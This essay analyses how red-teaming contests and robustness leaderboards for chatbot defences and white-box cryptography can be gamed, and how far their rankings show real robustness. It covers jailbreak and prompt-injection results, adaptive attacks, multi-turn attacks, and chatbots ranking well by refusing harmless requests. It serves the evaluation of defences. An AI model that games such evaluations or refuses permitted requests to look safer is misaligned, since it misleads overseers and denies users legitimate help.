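A limit on entries reduces the advantage of posting many variants, but it also keeps out designers with several different ideas, and it fails if one person can open several accounts. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for models that analyse tables of data, instead aims to publish every attempt to submit a result. It also offers to verify submissions by reproducing a random sample of the results, which takes its maintainers' time. A contest organiser could test the winner again in a second contest. If the ten programs were equally strong, the one that lasted 29 days would last ten days on average the second time. This would take another month of attackers' work, and attackers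 who remember the first contest would have to stay out of the second.

### Surviving without being stronger

A chatbot can withstand harmful requests by refusing harmless ones too. Scale AI's *Fortress* pairs each of 500 harmful prompts with a harmless one on a similar topic, but ranks models by the risk in their answers to the harmful prompts.

| Model | Risk score | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
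| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.0 | 21.1% |
| o3 | 16.0 | 7.4% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks first, but it refused nearly three times as many harmless requests as o3. This is a documented weakness of ranking by risk alone, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic made the model cautious to improve its rank. Scale AI publishes both the risk and refusal figures, so readers can see the trade-off.

Tests on harmless requests cost money to write and grade, and they reduce the number of defences left to rank. The SaTML contest's usefulness test excluded 28 of 72 defences. Defenders can still refuse as many harmless requests as the pass mark allows. A defender who knows the test prompts can also exempt them from refusal, so the organiser has to keep them private.

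Defenders can also benefit from answering slowly. If a chatbot takes a minute to reply instead of six seconds, attackers who wait for each reply make a tenth as many attempts in the same time, and the chatbot lasts ten times as long on average. WhibOx's efficiency score does little to discourage this. A program with an efficiency score of 4 drops to 3 if its designer makes it run half as fast. If breaking it then takes 2*t* instead of *t*, its points triple from 4*t*² to 3 × (2*t*)², or 12*t*².

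Nobody has reported slowing a program down for this purpose. However, the attackers among Barbu and colleagues gave up on one standard method because slow programs produced recordings too large to analyse. A limit on response time, such as the ten seconds that WhibOx allowed in 2024, prevents the most extreme slowdowns, but a tight limit would also exclude defences that use the extra time to check their answers. Ranking by attempts would not exclude them, but it brings the problems of counting attempts.

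Defenders can also rely on secrecy, and WhibOx invited "secretly designed" programs. The survival time of such a program includes the time attackers spend working out what it does. Barbu and colleagues found it impractical to study every program individually because of how the designers had disguised them. Automated attacks could break one of the two winning programs. The other was broken once someone had worked out its design, and a second program built the same way would presumably be broken sooner.

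Requiring entrants to explain their methods would let others judge how much a defence depends on secrecy, but some entrants will refuse or forget. *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which teams attacked AI systems that interpret driving scenes. The teams with the third and seventh best scores didn't submit the required report in time, so the organisers removed them from the official ranking. A company with a commercial design to protect might not enter a contest that requires such a report.

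A defender who runs a chatbot on its own server could also patch it during the contest. The defender could see from attackers' messages which approaches were close to working and block them before anyone succeeded. The leaderboard would then count the combined survival of several versions as one defence's result. The SaTML organisers prevented this by finishing the defence phase before the attack phase began. However, real owners patch their products, and testing a frozen version doesn't measure how quickly they respond. An organiser who wants to allow patches can restart the clock after each one and list every version separately.

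### Waiting to report a break

Attackers can distort a ranking by keeping a successful break to themselves. Suppose that a break pays *t*² points after *t* days, that only the first person to report it gets paid, and that rivals report a break with a constant hazard *h*. The chance that no rival has reported one by day *t* is *e*^(−*ht*), so the expected payment is

*t*² × *e*^(−*ht*).

This is highest at *t* = 2/*h*. If rivals need ten days on average, *h* is 0.1 and the best day to report is day 20.

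An attacker who finds a break on day 5 can report it immediately for 25 points. Waiting until day 20 gives a 22% chance of 400 points and otherwise nothing, for an average of 89. The first reported break then comes on day 12.8 on average, so a defence that lasted five days appears to have lasted more than twice as long. An attacker who finds a break after day 20 gains nothing by waiting. If points were proportional to *t* instead of *t*², the best day to report would be day 10, and if every break earned the same number of points, there would be no reason to wait.

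Waiting to report a break is even more attractive if later attackers also earn points. The attacker can watch the scoreboard and, as soon as a rival reports a break, submit the same key for nearly the same number of points. If the closing date is day 30, an attacker who finds a break on day 5 and does this earns about 259 points on average, and can hardly earn less than the 25 available at once. The main risk is being slow to notice the rival's report. If the rival reports on day 12, the key is worth 144 points at that moment and 121 a day later.

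WhibOx rewarded later attackers in this way in 2017 and again under its 2019 and 2024 rules. The first to report still finishes slightly ahead, so an attacker competing for first place has a reason to report just before a rival would, rather than as soon as possible.

No participant or organiser appears to have reported this tactic, and the organisers' 2019 slides don't mention it. According to Barbu and colleagues, every program in the 2021 contest broke within 35 hours, so nobody can have delayed a first break by longer than that. In the other editions, a late break could mean that the attacker needed that long or held back a finished break, and the published scores don't show which.

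A fixed bounty would remove the incentive, but it would also give attackers less reason to keep working on defences that have lasted a long time. Organisers of chatbot contests could instead judge every attempt, because their servers record the conversations, and date the break from when it happened, whether or not the attacker reports it. In Gray Swan's contest on indirect prompt injection, that would have meant judging about four times as many attempts as participants submitted. Automatic judging can also be hard, because attackers often get a chatbot to disguise the secret in its answer, as Debenedetti and colleagues found.

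### Saving attempts and adding false ones

Debenedetti and colleagues document two ways the SaTML count of successful chats went wrong. Some attackers extracted a secret in pieces over several chats, but only the last chat counted as a success. Others found the secret but didn't submit it, perhaps because they suspected a decoy, and later opened an empty chat to make their guess. Both were rare in the sample the researchers checked. Counting practice chats as well would capture more of the work behind a break, but attackers would then practise less, and the defences would face a weaker test.

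Attempt counts can also be inflated. On the invented scoreboard, D would overtake C in the ranking by attempts if someone sent it another 4,941 messages that had no chance of working, which would take a script about two hours at 40 a minute. Padding also distorts breaks per attempt, since doubling the attempts without adding a break halves the rate. D's owner has an obvious motive to do this, although no organiser has reported a case. Screening out filler helps, but a strict screen will also discard clumsy attempts by real beginners.

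Extra accounts make all of this easier. Registration for the SaTML contest was free, and each of the 163 registered teams received $20 of credit to use the models. Each team that extracted a defence's secret reduced that defence's score by 15%. A team that had broken a rival's defence could have repeated the attack from five more accounts and reduced the score by a further 56%.

WhibOx's rules leave a larger loophole. One person can hold several accounts, and designers know the keys to their own programs, so a designer could submit the key from a second account on the last day and collect the program's full score as an attacker. This would not affect the designers' prize, which depends on the program's peak score. Nobody did this with the winning program of 2019, which was still unbroken when the contest closed.

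Checking identities would close these gaps, except when several real people collude. But it might drive away any designers who want the anonymity that WhibOx allowed. Some skilled attackers would probably stay away as well, which would make every defence look stronger.

Attackers also reuse messages that work. The 5,461 successful SaTML chats began with 1,548 different messages. Reuse can be fair, since one message may break several defences, but an attacker who repeats a success against the same defence raises that defence's break rate without finding a new weakness. An organiser can count near-identical breaks once, if it can decide how similar they must be. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026) describes a contest on mathematical problems where the same question arises. To take first place, a solution must beat the current best by a set margin, which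 rules out trivial edits but also denies first place to small, genuine improvements.

### What organisers can choose

An organiser can change the result without altering any attempts. An earlier closing date leaves more defences unbroken, and a smaller prize would attract fewer skilled attackers, which would help every defence survive. An organiser may also have a personal stake, as in the first WhibOx contest, where two members of the organising committee belonged to the only team that broke the winning program.

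An organiser can give some developers an advantage by sharing more data with them, and Chatbot Arena is again the best-documented example. According to a passage from Singh and colleagues quoted in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), the Arena showed closed models to voters more often than open ones and removed fewer of them. Developers of closed models received 61.4% of the data from its comparisons, and access to such data improved results on the Arena by up to 112% without similar gains elsewhere (*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* reports both figures). The organiser of a red-teaming contest would give some developers the same advantage by sharing its log of attacks only with them. Sharing the log with everyone would be fairer but would also spread working attacks.

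How a ranking combines results from several tasks also affects how easily a developer can reach first place. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (May 2026), Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues imagined a developer who trains a model on some of a benchmark's tasks and so gets a perfect score on them. They calculated the smallest number of tasks each model would need to train on to rank first, using results from two benchmarks. MMLU, which tests knowledge of 57 subjects, had results for 22 models, and BIG-Bench Hard, which has 24 reasoning tasks, had results for 4,507. The table gives the number of tasks needed for the median model.

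| How the organiser combines tasks | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority: match or beat each rival on at least half the tasks | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate: average share of models matched or beaten on each task | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

An average is easy to manipulate because a large gain on one task can make up for small deficits on many. Suppose a model trails the leader by an average of two points over 57 subjects, a total of 114 points. If it scores 40% on two of them, training on those two until it scores 100% adds 120 points and puts it first. Under mean win rate, a perfect score on a task helps a model only if it overtakes rivals on that task. On MMLU, three of the 22 models could lead the average by training on five subjects or fewer, but only the model already in first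 place could lead on mean win rate that way.

These figures describe a best case for the developer, because Gordienko and colleagues assume that training always produces a perfect score and never harms performance on other tasks. In practice, training on leaked test questions may help only partly and may make a model worse at other tasks. The median also includes many weak models, and a model close to the top may need far fewer tasks than the median. The benchmarks don't measure defences, but a red-teaming organiser has to choose among the same rules when combining results for many harmful goals, and a defender who knows the goals can train against them.

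A weakness of mean win rate is that it depends on which defences take part. Suppose defence X is harder to break than Y on two goals out of three. If they are the only entrants, X wins. The organiser then admits two more defences, which are weaker than both on those two goals but fall between Y and X on the third. If each defence scores one point for every rival it beats on each goal, X now gets 3 + 3 + 0 = 6 and Y gets 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, so Y wins even though neither defence has changed.

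HELM, a set of AI benchmarks run by researchers, originally used mean win rate. In 2025 its new leaderboard used average scores instead, partly because an entrant's win rate depends on which others are entered. Under pairwise majority, the result between any two defences doesn't depend on the others, but the results can form a circle in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. The organiser can at least announce the rule, the closing date and the conditions of entry before the first attempt, so that it can't choose them to suit the results. If the rule turns out to be bad, though, the organiser has to keep it until the next contest.

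## Does a high rank mean a defence is robust?

Even if nobody games a contest, its ranking only shows how the defences fared against the people who entered, under that contest's rules. Critics of security contests made this point decades before people began attacking chatbots.

### The case against cracking contests

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1998) called contests "a terrible way to demonstrate security" in his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*. Companies were offering prizes to anyone who could break their products, and presenting an unclaimed prize as proof that a product was secure. Schneier gave three reasons why an unclaimed prize proves very little.

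The terms of cryptography contests are usually unfair to attackers. Cryptographers normally assume that an attacker knows everything about a system except the secret key, but many contests hid the method and supplied only an encrypted file. The designers of the FEAL encryption algorithm ran a contest like this in the mid-1980s. Nobody won, yet cryptographers who studied the algorithm itself broke it repeatedly. Contests also tend to define success narrowly, so an attacker who finds a serious weakness but cannot read the file wins nothing.

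Nobody controls who analyses the defence or what they try, either. If ten people work for 100 hours each, they may do 1,000 hours of useful analysis, but they may also all try the same things or all be beginners.

Finally, the prizes are too small for the work. At $125 an hour, which Schneier considered a conservative rate for a competent analyst, $10,000 pays for two weeks, and the analyst gets nothing if somebody else finishes first. AI contests pay no better. Gray Swan's $40,000 for its contest on indirect prompt injection comes to about $86 for each of the 464 participants, which pays for 41 minutes at Schneier's 1998 rate. Many people enter for practice or reputation, so they do more work than the money would pay for, but prizes this small are unlikely to draw many specialists away from paid work.

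A reply on the cypherpunks mailing list, *Re: The Fallacy of Cracking Contests*, added that a successful attacker may not tell anyone, because they could earn far more than the prize by waiting until the product ships and then using the break. A chatbot contest's log can reveal breaks that nobody reported, but not a method that an attacker develops on another copy of the model and never uses in the contest.

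### What a better contest can show

Schneier allowed for exceptions, and he considered the competition to choose AES, now a standard encryption algorithm, fair. His own team offered $10,000 for the best criticism of its algorithm, Twofish. The design was public, and entrants could win with any weakness, even one that fell short of a complete break.

The best reply to Schneier is that an AI contest can meet most of these conditions and doesn't have to rely on an unclaimed prize as evidence. The organiser can publish the rules and the designs, log every attempt, assign attackers at random and keep testing each defence after its first break. Suppose the same people then break X in 1% of attempts and Y in 8%. Even if they are mediocre attackers, the difference is evidence that X is harder for people like them to break, though it doesn't show that X is secure.

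This answers the objection about uncontrolled analysis better than the one about prizes. The specialists who stayed away may know a method that works on X and fails on Y, and the log would not show this. The ranking's value therefore depends on whether different attackers would produce the same order. FAR.AI's random and expert attacks found largely the same weaknesses in models, but both used the same collection of components. Attacking the same defences again with different people and methods would be a harder test.

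### Attacking the WhibOx programs again

After the 2017 WhibOx contest, Alpírez Bock and Treff re-examined all 94 programs to see how many could be broken by automated attacks (*Security Assessment of White-Box Design Submissions of the CHES 2017 CTF Challenge*). When the first method failed, they usually tried another.

| What broke the program | Programs |
|---|---|
| A standard automated attack | 50 |
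| The same attack after simple changes | 5 |
| A different automated attack | 14 |
| That second attack with manual work | 7 |
| A more advanced version of the first attack | 1 |
| None of these (by subtraction) | 17 |

The two automated attacks broke 64 programs without manual help, somewhat more than the 57 that Treff had counted earlier.

Survival time predicted the results well for the weakest programs. The 50 that fell to the first attack had all lasted only minutes in the contest, and 37 of them had no protection. Survival time was less predictive for the others. Only 13 programs had lasted a full day in the contest, but 17 withstood the new tests, so at least four of those 17 had lasted less than a day. An owner who relied on survival time would have grouped those four with the unprotected programs.

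The new tests don't give a true ranking to compare with the contest's. One program, priceless_stallman, lasted 1 hour and 18 minutes in the contest, but the analysis that later broke it took about 16 hours to run, so someone in the contest evidently found a quicker attack. Alpírez Bock and Treff also did not try every attack on every program, and they list doing so as a possible improvement.

They suggest grading designs by which attacks they resist and how efficiently they run. For the 2021 contest, Bauer, Drexler and colleagues (2022) provide some of the information needed in *Attacks Against White-Box ECDSA and Discussion of Countermeasures*, which gives an overview of which programs could be solved in which way. A grade based on known attacks would separate the four programs from the unprotected ones, but it would not measure resistance to attacks that nobody had invented yet.

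Three programs were still unbroken when the 2019 contest closed. *Defeating State-of-the-Art White-Box Countermeasures with Advanced Gray-Box Attacks* (Goubin, Rivain and Wang, 2020) later presented a new technique that defeated all three. The programs' designers had combined the best protections then known, including one intended to stop the method that had beaten the 2017 winner.

The closing date also hid a difference in how long the three could last. The winner's points and efficiency score imply that it had survived for 20.7 days at the close. The designers had posted one of the others on the same day as the winner and the remaining one three days before that, so all three had lasted about 20 to 24 days. According to Alpírez Bock and Treff, they eventually lasted 51, 50 and 30 days. So one broke within about ten days of the close, and the other two broke about a month after it.

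Alex Biryukov and Aleksei Udovenko designed all three programs and the 2017 winner. They won twice, two years apart, against largely different competitors, which is hard to attribute to luck. The contests seem to have identified the strongest designers, even though attackers eventually broke all their winning programs.

### Twelve published defences

The best evidence on AI defences comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection. Some of the defences add instructions to the prompt, some retrain the model, some filter inputs or outputs, and some run a hidden check that the attacker is assumed not to know about.

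The original tests had mostly used fixed attacks or weak automated ones. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, including some with attack success rates near zero in the original tests. For example, the success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions, rose from 2% to 96%.

The original rates would have badly misled a buyer who took them as a measure of safety, but they might have been more useful for comparing defences. Nasr and colleagues warn that their results are not comparable across all 12 defences, because they used different benchmarks, but they tested seven of the defences on the same agent tasks and with the same underlying models. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google has since replaced.

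| Defence | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Median queries to first break | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
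| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

The fixed attack gave the wrong level of robustness for every defence but roughly the right order. The rank correlation between the first two columns is 0.83, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relationship. With two other models, Llama 3.3 70B and MetaSecAlign, the correlation falls to between 0.3 and 0.4. With GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack failed whichever defence was in place, so it gave no order. The adaptive attack's success rate against the same eight systems ranged from 47% to 81%.

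PIGuard, a filter, ranks first against the adaptive attack with three of the four models and a close second with the fourth, GPT-5 Mini. This is good evidence that PIGuard is harder to break with this kind of attack. But adding it to Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly halved the share of ordinary tasks the system completed, so part of its lead may come from blocking harmless text too.

The query counts understate PIGuard's lead. Nasr and colleagues allowed up to 800 queries per scenario and calculated the median only from scenarios where the attack succeeded. PIGuard's median of 46 therefore excludes 29% of its scenarios, while the undefended model's median of 13 includes all of them.

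### People against the automated attack

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In the 29 scenarios that both the participants and the automated attack attempted, at least one participant succeeded every time, while the automated attack succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the participants, because hundreds of them may have tried a scenario that the automated attack tried once. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the automated attack. A large group of people may therefore break a defence that withstood one automated attack, even if most of them are individually less effective than that attack.

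The contest was less successful at measuring how much protection a defence adds. For each of five defences, participants attacked six models or model settings on the same task with and without the defence. In 17 of the 30 comparisons, a larger share of submissions succeeded with the defence than without it. For example, 28.8% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded without Spotlighting, and 43.7% succeeded with it.

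Spotlighting marks trusted text to help the model recognise it, so it is unlikely to have made the model that much easier to attack. More likely, different people tried the two versions, or the same people resubmitted methods that had already worked. Participants did not know that defences might be in use, so they were not deliberately avoiding the protected versions. Schneier's objection about uncontrolled analysis applies fully to these figures.

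The order of the models was more stable. In four of the five tasks, GPT-5 or GPT-5 Mini had the lowest break rates both with and without the defence. The exception was MELON, which cut the rate for most models but not for GPT-5 at its lower level of thinking. The contest could therefore distinguish some models fairly reliably but still give misleading results about the defences added to them.

### One message or a whole conversation

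A ranking can also change when attackers get more turns. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) reports Cisco's tests of 15 closed models. Each model faced 2,006 single messages and an average of about 466 attacks in longer conversations, where the attacker could respond to a refusal. The table shows nine of the models, ordered by their results on single messages.

| Model | Single messages that succeeded | Conversation attacks that succeeded |
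|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Amazon's Nova 2 Lite ranks 12th of the 15 models on single messages but first on conversations. GPT-5.4 drops from near the top on single messages to tenth on conversations. Both changes are too large to be due to chance.

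Much of the order is the same in both tests, though. Claude Opus 4.5 comes first in one and second in the other. In both, all five Claude models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 do better than Gemini 3 Pro and both settings of Grok. Amazon's three models account for most of the difference between the rankings.

The results for Amazon's three Nova models suggest that the tests differed in more than the number of turns. An attacker in a conversation can always begin with the best single message, so extra turns should not make the same request harder to obtain. Yet the success rate against all three models was at least 26 percentage points lower in conversations. Cisco used separate sets of attacks for the two tests and chose its prompts partly because they had high success rates. Amazon's models may have been weak against the requests or wording in the single-message set. The study is therefore strong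 evidence that the choice of test can change the ranking, but weaker evidence that conversation alone does so.

A model's break rate also depends on its settings. Turning on reasoning cut Grok 4.1 Fast's break rate in conversations from 88.3% to 43.5%. A leaderboard that listed only "Grok 4.1 Fast", without the reasoning setting, could be wrong by about 45 percentage points for some users.

Cisco tested models without the filters and system prompts that finished products normally have. In Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, Chang says such guardrails reduce the risk but do not eliminate it. Two products could therefore rank differently from the models inside them. Cisco also sells guardrails and promotes them in its summary of the study, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models are vulnerable without them. This is a reason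 to seek independent confirmation of its results, especially the absolute rates.

### Attackers outside the contest

Schneier imagines offering $10,000 to the first person who breaks into his home and steals a book. If nobody claims the money, perhaps no capable burglar heard about the offer. Someone may have forged the title to the house instead, which the contest would not count. Or a burglar may have got in and decided to come back when the house contained something worth more than the prize.

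AI contests have the same three problems. Their entrants may lack the skills of a professional criminal. Their rules cover conversations with the model, but a thief who wants a bank's customer records may find it easier to bribe an employee. Their scoring can also reward things a real attacker doesn't care about. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, a successful attack earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens, and the shortest one on each task won $200. This gave participants a reason to keep shortening an attack that already worked.

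Some of these differences may not change the ranking. If outside attackers use the same methods as the entrants but are twice as fast, every time-to-break halves and the order stays the same. But the order may change if they use different methods. Extra safety training made Qwen3-4B harder to break with two attacks and easier with a third, so a contest could have ranked the model with the extra training above or below the one without it, depending on which attacks the entrants used.

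### The second break

Time-to-break measures how long it takes to find an attack, not to reuse one. Two of the three WhibOx programs left unbroken in 2019 were so similar that Goubin and colleagues later broke both in the same way. They also published important parts of their code, so anyone attacking a program of that type would not have to start from the beginning. The winner lasted 51 days, but that is weak evidence of how long a close copy would last now.

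Suppose defence X takes 100 hours to break the first time and six minutes each time after that, because the same method works on every user. Defence Y takes 20 hours the first time and ten hours for each further break, because every user has a different version. X ranks far higher by time to break, but ten breaks take about 101 hours for X and 110 for Y, and a hundred breaks take about 110 hours for X and 1,010 for Y. X is therefore the better choice for an owner with one secret to protect, and Y for an owner with thousands of customers.

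These figures assume that the owner does nothing after the first break. If X's owner notices the break and blocks the method within an hour, only attackers who act quickly can reuse it. The fix also has to address the weakness, because the same method may still work after a small change. Alpírez Bock and Treff advise owners of white-box programs to use a different design strategy for each new version. A contest that ends at the first break doesn't show how well the new version holds up.

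### Moving to the weakest model

An attacker who wants dangerous information can often choose which model to ask. If several models are capable enough to provide it, the attacker only has to pay to break the cheapest one. FAR.AI estimated that a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons requests would cost $102 on Grok 4.5 and more than $14,200 on Claude Fable 5. If both models can provide the information, making Claude Fable 5 ten times as hard to break would not raise the attacker's cost, because the attacker could still use Grok 4.5 for $102.

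The model with the weakest defence determines how much effort an attacker needs only if that model is good enough for the task. A small model that answers every question about chemistry but gets most of the answers wrong may be of little use to the attacker. A ranking of defences that ignores what each model can do may therefore identify the wrong model as the attacker's easiest route.

Prompt injection is different because the attacker usually wants something that only one system can provide. Someone who wants to make a particular bank's assistant transfer money has to break that assistant, however weak the others are, so its rank matters a lot to the bank. A criminal willing to rob any bank will probably choose one with a weaker assistant. In that case, a high rank may protect one bank by diverting the criminal to another, without reducing the total number of thefts.

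### The claims that survive

The evidence supports comparisons between defences under stated conditions. One reasonable claim is that, in tests published in October 2025 with up to 800 queries from one automated attack, PIGuard made Gemini 2.5 Pro harder to break than six other defences did. Another is that Claude Opus 4.5 resisted Cisco's attacks better than Gemini 3 Pro in May 2026, both in single messages and in conversations. Neither result shows that PIGuard or Claude Opus 4.5 is secure, or that a different attacker would produce the same ranking.

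The budget is as important as the attacker. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. They argue that a defence should not count as secure in the cryptographic sense if a cluster of processors can defeat it in 24 hours. They also accept that filters can help stop unsophisticated attackers. An owner who faces only casual misuse may reasonably buy a filter that would fail their test.

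A claim about robustness also needs a date, because attacks improve while the defence stays the same. The 2019 WhibOx winner was still unbroken when the contest closed on 21 August, but someone had broken it by the end of September.
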